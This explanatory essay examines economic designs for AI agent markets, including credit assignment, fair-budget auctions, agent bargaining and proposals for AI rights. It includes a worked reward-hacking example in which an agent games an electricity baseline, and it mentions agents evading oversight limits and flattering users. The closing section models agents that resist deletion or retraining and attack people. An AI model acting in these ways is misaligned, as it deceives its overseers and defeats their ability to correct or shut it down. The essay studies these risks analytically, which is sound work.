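However, a price agreed in advance reflects what the buyer expected, and the contribution may turn out to be worth more or less. To pay for actual usefulness, someone has to measure it afterwards. One possible measure is how much worse the report would have been without a given agent, but this fails when contributions depend on each other. If the report is worthless without C's figures and also worthless without D's calculations, removing either agent loses all 100 credits of value, so each seems to deserve the full payment.

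Game theorists' standard solution is the Shapley value, which gives each participant the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could have joined. If only C and D matter, C adds nothing when it joins first and 100 when it joins second, so it gets 50, and so does D. But four agents can join in 24 orders and ten agents in more than 3.6 million, and the method requires estimating what every partial team would have achieved. Tomašev and colleagues do not commit to a formula. In the follow-up, they raise the same problem in assigning blame for harm, and expect it to be "highly non-trivial" with many agents.

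Even perfectly assigned credit would reward only what the customer values. If an agent fills a shared database with near-copies of existing text, its customer may be satisfied, but every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a fee for adding data, high for an entry that is 95% redundant and low for new, verifiable information. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. Setting it requires a good estimate of that harm, but redundant data is sometimes useful, for example as a backup.

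In the follow-up, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues also warn that buyers may favor agents that skip safety checks. These checks use processing power and time, so an agent that does them might charge 12 credits for a task that a careless rival does for 10. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they will choose the rival. The researchers suggest safety certificates for which buyers would pay extra, but admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

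### An experiment with payments that flow backwards

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a small version of such a chain. Their agents all ran on the same language model but had different instructions. Each agent had a condition for offering to act, a fixed bid and an account. At every step of a task, the willing agent with the highest bid acted. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and kept any reward the task produced at that step.

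Suppose three agents with bids of 2, 5 and 8 act in turn, and the last step earns a reward of 10. The first pays 2 to the system. The second pays 5 to the first, and the third pays 8 to the second and collects the 10. The profits are 3, 3 and 2, and nobody had to judge who contributed what. If the task fails and earns nothing, the third agent loses 8 while the other two still make a profit. After enough failures, the third agent goes bankrupt. Unless another agent is willing to pay for the second agent's work, the losses then spread to the earlier agents, starting with the second.

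Agents also paid rent between tasks. The system replaced any agent whose account fell below zero with a corrected version, and it made variations of the richest agents. Qi and colleagues tested the method on questions about company filings. The group averaged 52.5% correct across runs, compared with 45% for a single agent with access to all the tools. Accuracy fell to 48% without the auction and to 26% without corrected versions of failed agents. Selection among agents therefore seems to have mattered more than the auction, although the payments also helped determine which agents failed.

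On mathematics problems, the best run scored 57.0%, above the 51.9% the same model scored working alone without restrictions, but the average run scored only 43.9%.

The experiment shows that payments between neighbours in a chain can guide a group of agents without anyone calculating each agent's share. It is weaker evidence about an open economy. Qi and colleagues chose the reward, so the agents had no principals with rival interests. The system also fixed each agent's bid when the agent joined, so no agent could learn to overcharge or bluff.

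### Why agents might specialise

Tomašev and colleagues expect a credit system to lead to a division of labour. Each agent has a reason to concentrate on the contributions that earn it the most and leave the rest to others. This holds even if one agent is better at everything. Suppose agent X can check 12 filings or write 6 summaries in an hour, while agent Y can check 8 filings or write 1 summary. X gives up checking only 2 filings for each summary it writes, while Y gives up 8. Because of this difference, which economists call comparative advantage, the two get more done if X writes and Y checks.

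The agents need a way to find such arrangements. Tomašev and colleagues mention COALESCE, a proposed framework that would let an agent split a task into parts and compare the cost of doing each part itself with the cost of hiring a specialist.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a generalist would take over their economy by adding an agent with all the tools to a population of specialists with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly after about eleven tasks and then shrank back to a single agent, while two of the specialist groups grew to between five and eight agents. According to Qi and colleagues, the specialists developed more precise instructions, while the generalist accumulated broad but diluted ones. The experiment shows that specialists can survive competition from a generalist, but not that general agents would become specialists, because the specialists were there from the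 start.

The comparison with human labour is also limited because a company can copy a skilled agent at once, whereas a surgeon's skill is valuable partly because others need years to acquire it. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argues that familiar market institutions suit people, who must learn skills and cannot be duplicated or split, and that agents need not share these limits. In his simulation, a copy of an agent's competence can be a new independent supplier, extra licensed capacity that creates no new participant, or one of several successors that inherit only some of the original's obligations.

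These rules would affect who gains from specialisation. If every copy is an independent supplier, competition among copies may push down the price of the skill. But an owner who can license unlimited capacity of the best agent may end up with the whole niche. Specialisation is plausible, but many people and companies could share in the proceeds, or only a few.

### An auction with equal budgets

Agents also need scarce resources, such as processing power, private datasets and priority in a queue. In an unplanned market, these would go to the users with the most money and the best agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose allocating them through an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin described in 1981.

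Dworkin asked what a society should equalise if it wants to treat people as equals. According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review in the *Philosophical Review*, he chose resources over welfare and wanted people's shares to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up with more because they work or save more, but not because they have more talent.

Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people on an island who receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for everything there. As *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* explains, the auction divides the lots further and further until everything sells and nobody wants to run it again. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own.

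In the version for agents, every user gets the same amount of an agent currency, and the users' agents bid for shared resources. Users may have to approve large bids. The auction doesn't include the agents themselves. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving out new credits from time to time so the allocation can follow people's changing priorities.

Suppose two users, Mia and Omar, have 100 credits each. The auction offers 10 units of compute (processing power) and 10 units of data. Mia values each unit of compute at 3 points and each unit of data at 1 point, and Omar values them the other way round. At a price of 10 credits a unit, Mia's agent spends everything on compute and Omar's spends everything on data, which uses up all 20 units. If compute cost 8 credits a unit, Mia's agent would want 12.5 units when only 10 exist, and the price would rise.

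Mia gets 30 points from her 10 units of compute, and Omar gets 30 from his 10 units of data. Each would get 10 points from the other's bundle, so neither envies the other. An equal split, five units of each resource per person, would have given them 20 points each. The auction does better than the equal split because Mia and Omar want different things and their bids reflect this.

### What happens when one agent is weaker

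Tomašev and colleagues hope that equal budgets will reduce the unfair advantage of users with more capable agents. To test this, suppose Omar's agent is worse than Mia's and gets half as much out of any resource, so a unit of data now yields 1.5 points for Omar and a unit of compute yields 0.5. Data is still three times as useful to him as compute, so his agent makes the same bids and wins the same 10 units. He gets 15 points and Mia gets 30.

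The allocation still passes the envy test, since Mia's compute would give Omar only 5 points and Omar's data would give Mia only 10. The test misses the inequality because it compares only what the two users bought, and the inequality comes from what their agents can do with it. If the comparison included the agents, Omar would envy Mia, because he would get 30 points from his own data with her agent.

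Equal budgets help by preventing a rich user from outbidding a poor one, but they don't offset differences in the agents' abilities. Tomašev and colleagues partly concede this when they note that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or use resources more efficiently. The early studies they cite also suggest that bidding will take skill. Agents in those studies successfully divided resources through repeated auctions, but the studies assumed that each agent could judge the later consequences of giving way now.

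A weak agent could also make the envy test misleading. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might apply the test on their users' behalf. If Omar's agent wrongly believed he wanted compute, it could buy the wrong bundle and then report that it was satisfied.

The designers could compensate Omar with a larger budget, but to equalise the results in this example, they would have to give him about 171 of the 200 credits and leave Mia about 29. Compute would then cost 5 credits a unit and data 15. Omar would buy all the data and about 4.3 units of compute, and both users would end up with roughly 17 points. The total would fall from 45 points to 34, a loss that economists call the price of fairness. Mia would also envy Omar, because his bundle would be worth about 23 points to her. Giving Omar an agent as good as Mia's would instead bring both users to 30 points, without any envy.

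Dworkin knew that an auction of resources does not deal with unequal talents. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* lecture notes explain that the envy test fails once real markets operate after the auction, since some people end up with less through no choice of their own. He therefore added an imaginary insurance market, in which people who face equal risks decide how much cover to buy against disability or a lack of talent. Their decisions would indicate how much compensation society owes. Even this may not be enough, since someone who cannot work might receive a generous payment and still envy those who can, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* points out.

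Tomašev and colleagues adopt Dworkin's auction without his insurance. Adding the insurance would raise the question of whether a good agent is more like a talent or a reward for effort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sorts theories of justice by which personal characteristics they treat as morally arbitrary, such as abilities or holdings of land. A user might have a better agent because she saved for it or because she was born rich, and on Dworkin's view only saving would justify a better result.

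### Markets steered towards a public goal

An auction is meant to satisfy people's existing individual preferences fairly. Tomašev and colleagues also want to use agent markets for shared goals, such as slowing climate change or preparing for pandemics. They borrow the idea of a mission economy from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should shape markets around ambitious public goals. Agents would be paid for progress toward the goal.

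One pilot project suggested in the proposal is a university campus that uses agents to manage its energy grid. The university might pay one credit for every kilowatt-hour a building cuts from its evening electricity use. The agent running the car chargers could earn a lot by waiting until night to charge the cars. A laboratory's agent would keep the freezers on and earn little. Nobody would have to plan what each building should do, and software could read the meters and pay the agents.

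Tomašev and colleagues tentatively suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complicated and harder to predict. They see the use of AI in supply chains as an early example. They expect more trouble where agents have to work with people. This concern applies to a campus, where many people want to charge their cars at six o'clock.

They also acknowledge that mission policy has yet to bear fruit in many areas where people have proposed it, and they report five criticisms that Kirchherr and colleagues published in 2023:

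- **Normativity bias:** planners treat a complex problem as if it had one simple and obviously right goal.
- **Top-down governance:** supporters of missions overlook the failings of central decision-makers and their ties to private interests.
- **Stakeholder monotony:** the same few kinds of organisation take part, and charities and local initiatives count for too little.
- **Winner-picking:** the measures of success favour a particular industry or solution.
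- **Unintended consequences:** progress on one goal damages another, as when an environmental policy holds back growth in poorer countries.

Agent markets could help most with the problem of winner-picking, where a funder chooses a solution in advance. If the university pays for lower evening electricity use however a building achieves it, batteries and timers can compete on equal terms. Tomašev and colleagues recommend this focus on outcomes. Letting small local groups earn credits might also widen participation. But better coordination does not make a goal more legitimate, and agents that pursue a bad goal efficiently may do more damage before anyone corrects it.

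Agents may also satisfy the terms of a mission without serving its purpose, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the university measures each building's reduction against its use in the previous week, and a building normally uses 100 kilowatt-hours an evening. Its agent could run the heating at full power for a week to raise that use to 140, then return to 100 and collect 40 credits an evening. The university would pay for a reduction even though the campus had used more electricity than normal.

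Tomašev and colleagues think it may be easier to align agents with a specific mission than with human values in general, because people can state a mission more clearly. The heating example shows why clarity is not enough, since the agent followed a perfectly clear payment rule. Their argument that markets allow quick corrections is stronger. The university could change the rule, for instance by comparing each building with similar ones, but only after somebody noticed the trick.

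The follow-up paper recommends that overseers hide some of their measures and change them often, because advanced agents will probably learn to stay just below any fixed limit. This could help catch cheating, but overseers can't hide the payment rule, because agents that don't know what earns credits have no reason to pursue the mission.

### What the proposal takes for granted

The auction works only if agents know what their users want and how badly they want it. Tomašev and colleagues say agents would need a deep understanding of their users and precise instructions. They also list faults in current agents that would distort bids, including inventing facts and flattering users. People may also change their behaviour to fit what an AI system expects of them. This adds to the problem Trivedi and colleagues raised, that a system may help create the preferences it satisfies.

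The proposal also needs nearly everyone to take part. A third person without an agent would get none of the 20 units that Mia and Omar divided, and an envy test among bidders would not reveal this. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who lack an agent, or don't want one, would need some other mechanism, but they don't specify one. To keep budgets equal, the market must also verify that each account belongs to a different person, since otherwise one user could collect many.

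Tomašev and colleagues assume that society has already chosen a mission's goal through consensus and suitable democratic processes. This leaves out much of the political difficulty. People who agree that the climate matters still disagree about who should bear the costs, and the five criticisms largely concern what goes wrong when planners ignore such disagreements. If agents could direct effort towards a mission on an unprecedented scale, as Tomašev and colleagues hope, the choice of goal would matter more than it does in an ordinary government programme.

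Finally, someone must have the authority to issue the credits, set the payments and exclude agents that break the rules. Tomašev and colleagues call for public bodies to take an active part, including international bodies when a problem is global. Those who profit from the default path, such as the owners of the most capable agents, would have reason to resist equal budgets and to seek control of the authority once it existed. The follow-up treats such capture as a critical vulnerability, since powerful people or a group of agents could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. It calls for ways to keep the governors accountable and incorruptible but does not specify any.

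## Personal agents that bargain for everyone

The auction in the Google DeepMind proposal needs an authority to issue credits and set the rules. Krier would leave far more to individuals and their personal agents. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote his 2025 essay in a personal capacity. In the essay, an agent knows, for example, that its user tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and that the user would share a car to work if this added less than ten minutes.

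The British government's research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) is building a programme around a similar idea. Its plan, *Scaling Trust* (2025, revised February 2026), describes agents as "our faithful representatives", which would each hold their user's private information and deal with other agents, people and institutions. ARIA concentrates on tools for secure dealings and leaves it to the AI industry to make agents capable and loyal. It believes that research on these tools can start even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. That may be true, but users will benefit only if their agents are faithful.

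### A price for driving down the street

Krier's main example is a delivery truck choosing a route. A family with an asthmatic child lives on one possible street, so their agent announces a high price for entry. The truck's agent compares the fees on that street with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital quickly, the residents' agents drop the price to zero or pay to clear the way.

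Krier gives no figures, so suppose that using the street saves a truck's owner €9 and that the fumes cost each of twenty households €0.60, or €12 in all. That trip does more harm than good, but a second truck's trip would save its owner €15 and is worth making. A ban would stop both trips, and having no rule would allow both. A fee of €12, paid to the residents, would keep out only the first truck, and no official would have to know how much either trip saves.

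The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing and rights are clear, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. "Efficient" means that no further deal could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If wealth does not affect what people are willing to pay, the truck will also take the same route whoever starts with the right.

Suppose the residents have a right to clean air. The first truck's owner would have to pay them €12 to save €9, so the truck takes the other route. If the owner has the right to drive through, the households can offer €0.50 each to keep the truck away. The truck again takes the other route, because the owner gets €10 for giving up €9 and each household pays €0.50 to avoid a loss of €0.60.

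That deal creates only €3 of value, or €0.15 per household, so a trade this small needs agents to keep transaction costs low.

The result changes if the households are too poor to pay more than €0.30 each, even though compensating each for its loss would still take €0.60.

| Who holds the right | What each household can pay | Possible offers | Truck's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | €0.60 | Truck offers up to €9, households want €12 | Detour |
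| Truck | €0.60 | Households offer up to €12, truck wants €9 | Detour |
| Households | €0.30 | Truck offers up to €9, households want €12 | Detour |
| Truck | €0.30 | Households offer up to €6, truck wants €9 | Through the street |

When households are poor, whether the child with asthma breathes the fumes depends on who holds the right at the start. Either outcome is efficient, because the parties could not agree on a further deal. Krier accepts this point and notes that a poor farmer might accept a low price from a rich factory for the right to pollute just because the farmer needs cash. People also tend to demand more for giving up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and Krier leaves open whether agents should correct this tendency or respect it.

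### Trades that nobody attempts today

Krier expects the same method to work far beyond traffic. When he lived in London, residents of his neighbourhood got cars banned at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. With agents, a taxi could pay a fee to cut through. A health insurer's agent could offer a lower premium to a customer whose agent discourages sugary purchases. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition at once and name a joint price.

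Shahidi and colleagues argue that because agents don't get tired or bored, they can keep many negotiations open for months, and could start looking in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. They add that agents could ask awkward questions. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of how the employer will react, but if all applicants' agents routinely ask every permitted question, the employer learns nothing about an applicant from the question.

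Agents could also make it practical to use better market rules. In the deferred acceptance method, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, each applicant applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At that point, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. The method needs long rankings, which are tedious to produce, but an agent could draw one up from a paragraph about what its user wants. This may be more likely to work than Krier's street, because applicants gain nothing by lying about their preferences and nobody has to agree on a price.

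ARIA adds contracts that people cannot make today. For example, a borrower could show a lender their financial history and receive cryptographic proof that the lender had deleted it after deciding on the loan.

### Homeowners who hold out

Some deals need many people's consent. In another of Krier's examples, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood and has to find a price every homeowner will accept. One owner could demand an absurd sum, because any owner can block the project.

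Krier's solution is a voluntary "bargaining club". Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He argues that honesty is then the best strategy. Overstating a minimum might make the deal fail, and it won't increase the owner's payment because the club pays everyone a common price.

This is not true in general. Suppose ten owners would each accept €10,000, and the developer's secret limit is equally likely to be anywhere between €90,000 and €130,000. The club divides the price equally. If everyone is honest, it asks for €100,000 and has a 75% chance of success, but each owner receives only their minimum and gains nothing. If one owner claims €20,000, the club asks for €110,000. The chance of a deal falls to 50%, but a deal now brings each owner €11,000, so the dishonest owner gains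 €500 on average.

A club can make honesty the best strategy if an owner's payment does not depend on the minimum that owner reports. Suppose three owners have minimums of €10,000, €20,000 and €60,000, and everyone knows that the developer would pay €120,000. The club could pay each owner €120,000 minus the other two owners' reported minimums. The payments would be €40,000, €50,000 and €90,000, and nobody could gain by lying. But they add up to €180,000, so someone would have to contribute the €60,000 that the developer would not.

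### What honesty costs two bargainers

The shortfall is not a peculiarity of one badly designed club. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that a similar problem affects even one buyer and one seller bargaining over a single object. Their result has five conditions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other, and the two values are independent.
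- Each value can lie anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no set of rules can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, however long or cleverly they haggle. Any way of bargaining can be replaced by a broker who asks both sides for their true values, works out how each would have bargained, and carries out the result. If someone could gain by lying to this broker, they could also have gained by bargaining differently. It is therefore enough to show that no broker can succeed when neither side can gain by lying. This covers every way of haggling, including any that AI agents might invent.

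Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €100. Under one of the best possible rules, each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. A seller who values the object at €40 does best to ask for about €52, and a buyer who values it at €60 does best to offer about €48. They don't trade, although a deal would have created €20 of value. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least €25.

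This rule misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still obtain about 84% of the possible gains. To complete every worthwhile trade, an outsider would have to contribute at least €16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average possible gain. The theorem therefore rules out perfect bargaining, but imperfect bargaining could still leave a street better off than a ban would.

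### When everyone has to agree

The prospects are worse for large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent. Each person privately knows what they would gain or lose, and these amounts are independent. Under very mild further conditions, the chance that the group says yes when yes is efficient falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

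Suppose a building would cost each household an amount equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €1,000, and the developer can afford to pay €900 per household. The average loss is €500, so with many households the project is almost certainly worthwhile. If the developer offers everyone €900, each household has a 90% chance of accepting. The chance that all accept is 35% with ten households, 12% with twenty and about 0.003% with a hundred.

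The developer would like to pay more to the few households that would lose more than €900. If it did, every household would have a reason to claim to be one of them, and in a large group one household's exaggeration hardly affects the chance of a deal. This is a serious problem for Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents, whose agents can find one another in a moment but still have to learn how much each resident would really lose.

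### What agents could and could not change

Both results hold even when talking takes no time or effort. So lowering transaction costs, which is central to Krier's argument, does not remove this obstacle, and agents can help only by changing another condition.

The most direct way to limit exaggeration is to make valuations less private. A truck's agent could prove how long the detour is, and a family's agent could prove that the child has asthma. ARIA is interested in agents that can read each other's code and verifiably bind themselves to a promise. But nobody can easily prove how much they dislike an ugly building. And a user who would gain from exaggeration may prefer an agent that bluffs, or may mislead an honest one.

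Agents could also bring more traders together. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites studies showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Agents that search widely could therefore help someone who needs a taxi or a hotel room, since a seller who bluffs will lose the customer to another. Searching widely can't help with the street, because only its twenty households can sell the right to pollute it.

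People's attitudes to risk also matter. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can trade efficiently despite private information if they are risk-averse enough or if wealth affects their choices enough. This is more encouraging for the sale of a house than for a fee of €0.60, since hardly anyone worries about losing so little. Agents may also bargain over several matters at once, and economists are still working out how this changes the problem. Figueroa and Skreta's *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (2026) analyses the case of two parties and two assets.

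Finally, a society could make some deals less voluntary. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that rules can be honest, efficient and unsubsidised if people can be required to join deals from which they expect to lose. Krier considers two steps in this direction for owners who name extreme prices to block a project. Their votes could count for less over time, or they could pay a regular tax on the price they name. With a 1% annual tax, an owner who values a home at €500,000 but demands €10 million would pay €100,000 a year instead of €5,000.

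Such a tax deters wild exaggeration more reliably than modest exaggeration. An owner who adds €100,000 to the claim pays an extra €1,000 a year. If there is a 3% chance each year that a developer will pay the claimed price, the exaggeration brings in €3,000 a year on average, so it is worthwhile. A much higher rate would push owners to claim too little. The tax also falls most heavily on people who really are very attached to their homes, including those who cannot afford it.

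Krier would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate everyone who loses from the veto, such as people who would have paid lower rents. This could deter selfish obstruction, but residents who have to pay whenever they veto a project no longer have a full right to refuse. The safeguards may well be sensible, but they remove some of the voluntariness that makes the proposal attractive.

### Unequal agents and unequal rights

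Krier expects good agents to become so cheap that a billionaire's will be no better than anyone else's, as is already true of phones. Until then, governments or charities could pay for a basic agent for everyone, as the state pays for public defenders. He suggests vouchers modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, with generous support for democratic decisions and healthcare but none for parking disputes. Or everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to use as they like.

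His prediction about prices is plausible but uncertain. Shahidi and colleagues agree that software is almost free to copy, but add that an agent might perform better with more computing power, in which case the price could rise with the stakes. If extra computing power soon stops making much difference, companies may give agents away and earn money from advertising, which would raise doubts about whose interests those agents serve.

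Even a perfect, free agent would not help the poor households on the street, because they could pay only €6 and the truck's owner wanted €9. The households would need more money or a right to clean air.

Krier calls the choice of initial rights "constitutional". He would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. Some questions, such as a neighbourhood's character, could go to a vote in which wealth doesn't count. He also thinks agents could improve democracy by taking part in continuous deliberation on citizens' behalf. Yet he describes existing political systems as slow, captured and dysfunctional, and the fairness of every later bargain would depend on how they settle these initial rights.

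### Law, provider and user

Krier compares an agent's loyalties to a set of nested Russian dolls. The outermost doll is the law, so an agent may not help its user commit fraud or hire a hitman. The next is the terms of the company that provides the agent, which may rule out certain topics, for instance. The innermost is the user, whose interests the agent should pursue within those limits. Krier leaves the state several duties, including enforcing contracts and forbidding harms that nobody should be able to buy, such as the release of a pathogen.

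This arrangement makes it clear what an agent should do if its user asks for something illegal. It gives less guidance when the provider's interests conflict with the user's, for example if the provider earns a commission from one of two hotels. Krier relies on competition here, expecting customers to notice disloyal agents quickly and switch with almost no difficulty. But a traveller who pays €20 too much may never find out, and an agent that has learned someone's preferences over many years is hard to replace unless the user can transfer that knowledge to a new one.

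### Friction that carries information

Some transaction costs are useful. A good job application takes an evening to write, so an employer who receives one learns that the applicant is interested. If agents can write a thousand in a minute, employers will receive more applications and learn less from each. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that this is already happening. Local politics could face the same problem. Officials can see that a planning matter is important to a resident who spends an evening at a meeting about it, but they learn very little from an objection sent automatically.

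Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to bring back some transaction costs. Social networks might charge for each post, and Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, already lets website owners charge AI agents for visits. A fee can replace effort as a sign of interest without taking up anyone's time. However, a fee of €5 per application deters a poor applicant more than a rich one, while an evening's work takes the same amount of time from both. The objection therefore means that the best transaction cost is sometimes above zero, but it does not defeat the case for agents.

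### AI also makes central control easier

Krier's case against central planning draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner could collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection by turning knowledge that only people on the spot used to have into data that others can copy, and by letting one decision-maker process much more of it.

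They model a company with a headquarters and *N* local managers, such as the managers of a chain of cafés. Central direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort by *λ*, but headquarters can handle only *K* sites at once. A manager could earn a share *α* of the ordinary return without headquarters. If all managers are alike, central ownership produces more value whenever

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

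With ten managers and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* must exceed about 2.5 for the company to centralise if headquarters can handle five sites. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, a *λ* of 1.24 is enough, so the company would centralise even if coordination brought only modest benefits.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart later used its sales data to decide centrally what every store would stock. These cases involve older technology inside companies, so they are only suggestive about powerful AI and whole cities. The model also compares two forms of ownership by how much value they produce, but an efficient government may still abuse its power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation.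 They add that very individual preferences may remain hard to predict and that privacy laws can stop anyone from pooling the data.

The argument still creates a dilemma for Krier. If agents keep their users' valuations private, the two impossibility results apply and many good deals will fail. If valuations become easy to verify, bargaining will work better, but a city could use the same data to set the truck's fee itself. The case for bargaining would then depend less on what planners cannot know and more on whether people trust planners with the data.

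### Who runs the marketplace

Private companies could also become the central planners. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a user brings to a shopping site from one that the site lends to its visitors, which they call a "bowling-shoe" agent. The borrowed agent is convenient and may know the site's products better, but it can steer customers towards whatever earns the site most, and the site has no reason to let it mention better offers elsewhere.

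Platforms have reasons to keep out outside agents, which use data the platform paid to collect and deprive it of chances to influence customers. Some platforms already try to block them through lawsuits, terms of service and instructions to automated visitors. If this continues, agents may trade mainly inside closed systems like today's app stores. The owner of such a system could screen out fraudsters and compensate users for an agent's mistakes, but it could also charge high fees and exclude competitors.

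ARIA's answer is to develop open security tools that let two agents find each other and check each other's promises without a platform in between. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that regulators should require platforms to work with outside agents, but warn that platforms may invest less in good data if anyone can use it without paying. Krier's expectation that users will abandon disloyal agents depends on how this conflict turns out, because people can switch only to agents that the marketplace admits.

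## Agents with goals of their own: trade with people or exclusion of people

Krier's proposal works only if each agent is loyal to its user. Some optimists think people could prosper even among agents that pursue goals of their own. They expect that such agents would still want goods and services from people, and would lose less by buying them than by fighting for them. Critics reply that a strong enough agent could take what it wants, or could trade only with other agents.

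### Law instead of shared values

Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes a 2009 blog post in which the economist Robin Hanson compared a future full of vastly superior robots to a country where one might retire. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their new neighbours to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law that they used among themselves, Hanson argued, people could live on their savings in a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

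The argument depends heavily on robots relying on property law in their own dealings. If they do, they have a reason to maintain it, and people benefit from a system they could not defend alone. But people would be less protected than the retirees abroad they are compared to, who can usually go home if the host country turns against them.

### Why present law could lead to conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, have since made a more detailed argument. Their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), proposes giving advanced agents the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. The proposal is meant to protect people, so it does not depend on whether agents are conscious or can suffer.

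Salib and Goldstein focus on moderately powerful agents that can reason strategically and have goals in conflict with people's. Such an agent might escape human control but would run a real risk in a fight. People can switch off a weaker agent. If an agent is strong enough to win with almost no losses, they think people would die whether or not it had rights.

Under present law, an agent is its developer's property. If the agent's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, and a possible replacement's goals would overlap by 80%, the developer has good reason to delete or retrain the agent. The agent could not achieve its goals if that happened, so it has reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the developer, which gives the agent a reason to disable them too.

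Salib and Goldstein model people and agents as the two players in a game. An "attack" is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an agent down.

| | People leave agents alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave people alone | Agents get 3,000, people get 3,000 | Agents get 0, people get 5,000 |
| Agents attack | Agents get 5,000, people get 0 | Agents get 1,000, people get 1,000 |

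This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation could resemble a different game, such as Chicken. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

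Threatening agents with punishment does not help in this game, because an agent that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a ban on deletion may not be enough

A simpler reform would forbid companies to delete agents but still let them control nearly all of the agents' work. In the model, an agent that obeys would then get 1,500 instead of 0, while people would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The result is peaceful because the agent would get only 1,000 from war, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving agents alone.

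This peace is also fragile. If people became kinder and left agents alone, people would be less safe, because an agent could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. The peace also depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to make obedience worthwhile for agents. This would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving agents alone, so no level of protection would satisfy both sides.

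Salib and Goldstein also doubt that such protection would last. People lose whatever agents gain from it, so agents would expect people to withdraw it once the losses became large.

### How small deals add up

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. People and agents could not rely on a contract that forbids war, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as one in which an agent designs a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes.

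Salib and Goldstein give each deal the payoffs from the earlier hotel-room dilemma and assume that courts remove the incentive to cheat, so each side earns 3 points per deal. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Since trade can continue after that, peace becomes more profitable than attacking.

However, war remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by trading (0). An agent for which long-run trade is worth 5,001 should therefore trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that people will too. If trade is worth 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. Peace is robust only if trade is worth much more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein think law can also help here, because granting the rights would signal that people intend to trade.

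They also leave out the possibility that trade will end or that the parties care less about distant gains, and suggest that including this would generally just increase the number of deals required. But more deals are enough only if trade is likely enough to continue. If there is a 99.9% chance of another deal after each one, the expected total is 3,000 points however long trade might last, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. The chance has to exceed 99.94% for trade to be worth more. This is not very demanding if the parties make thousands of deals a day, but the model does not show that enough patience always makes peace the better choice.

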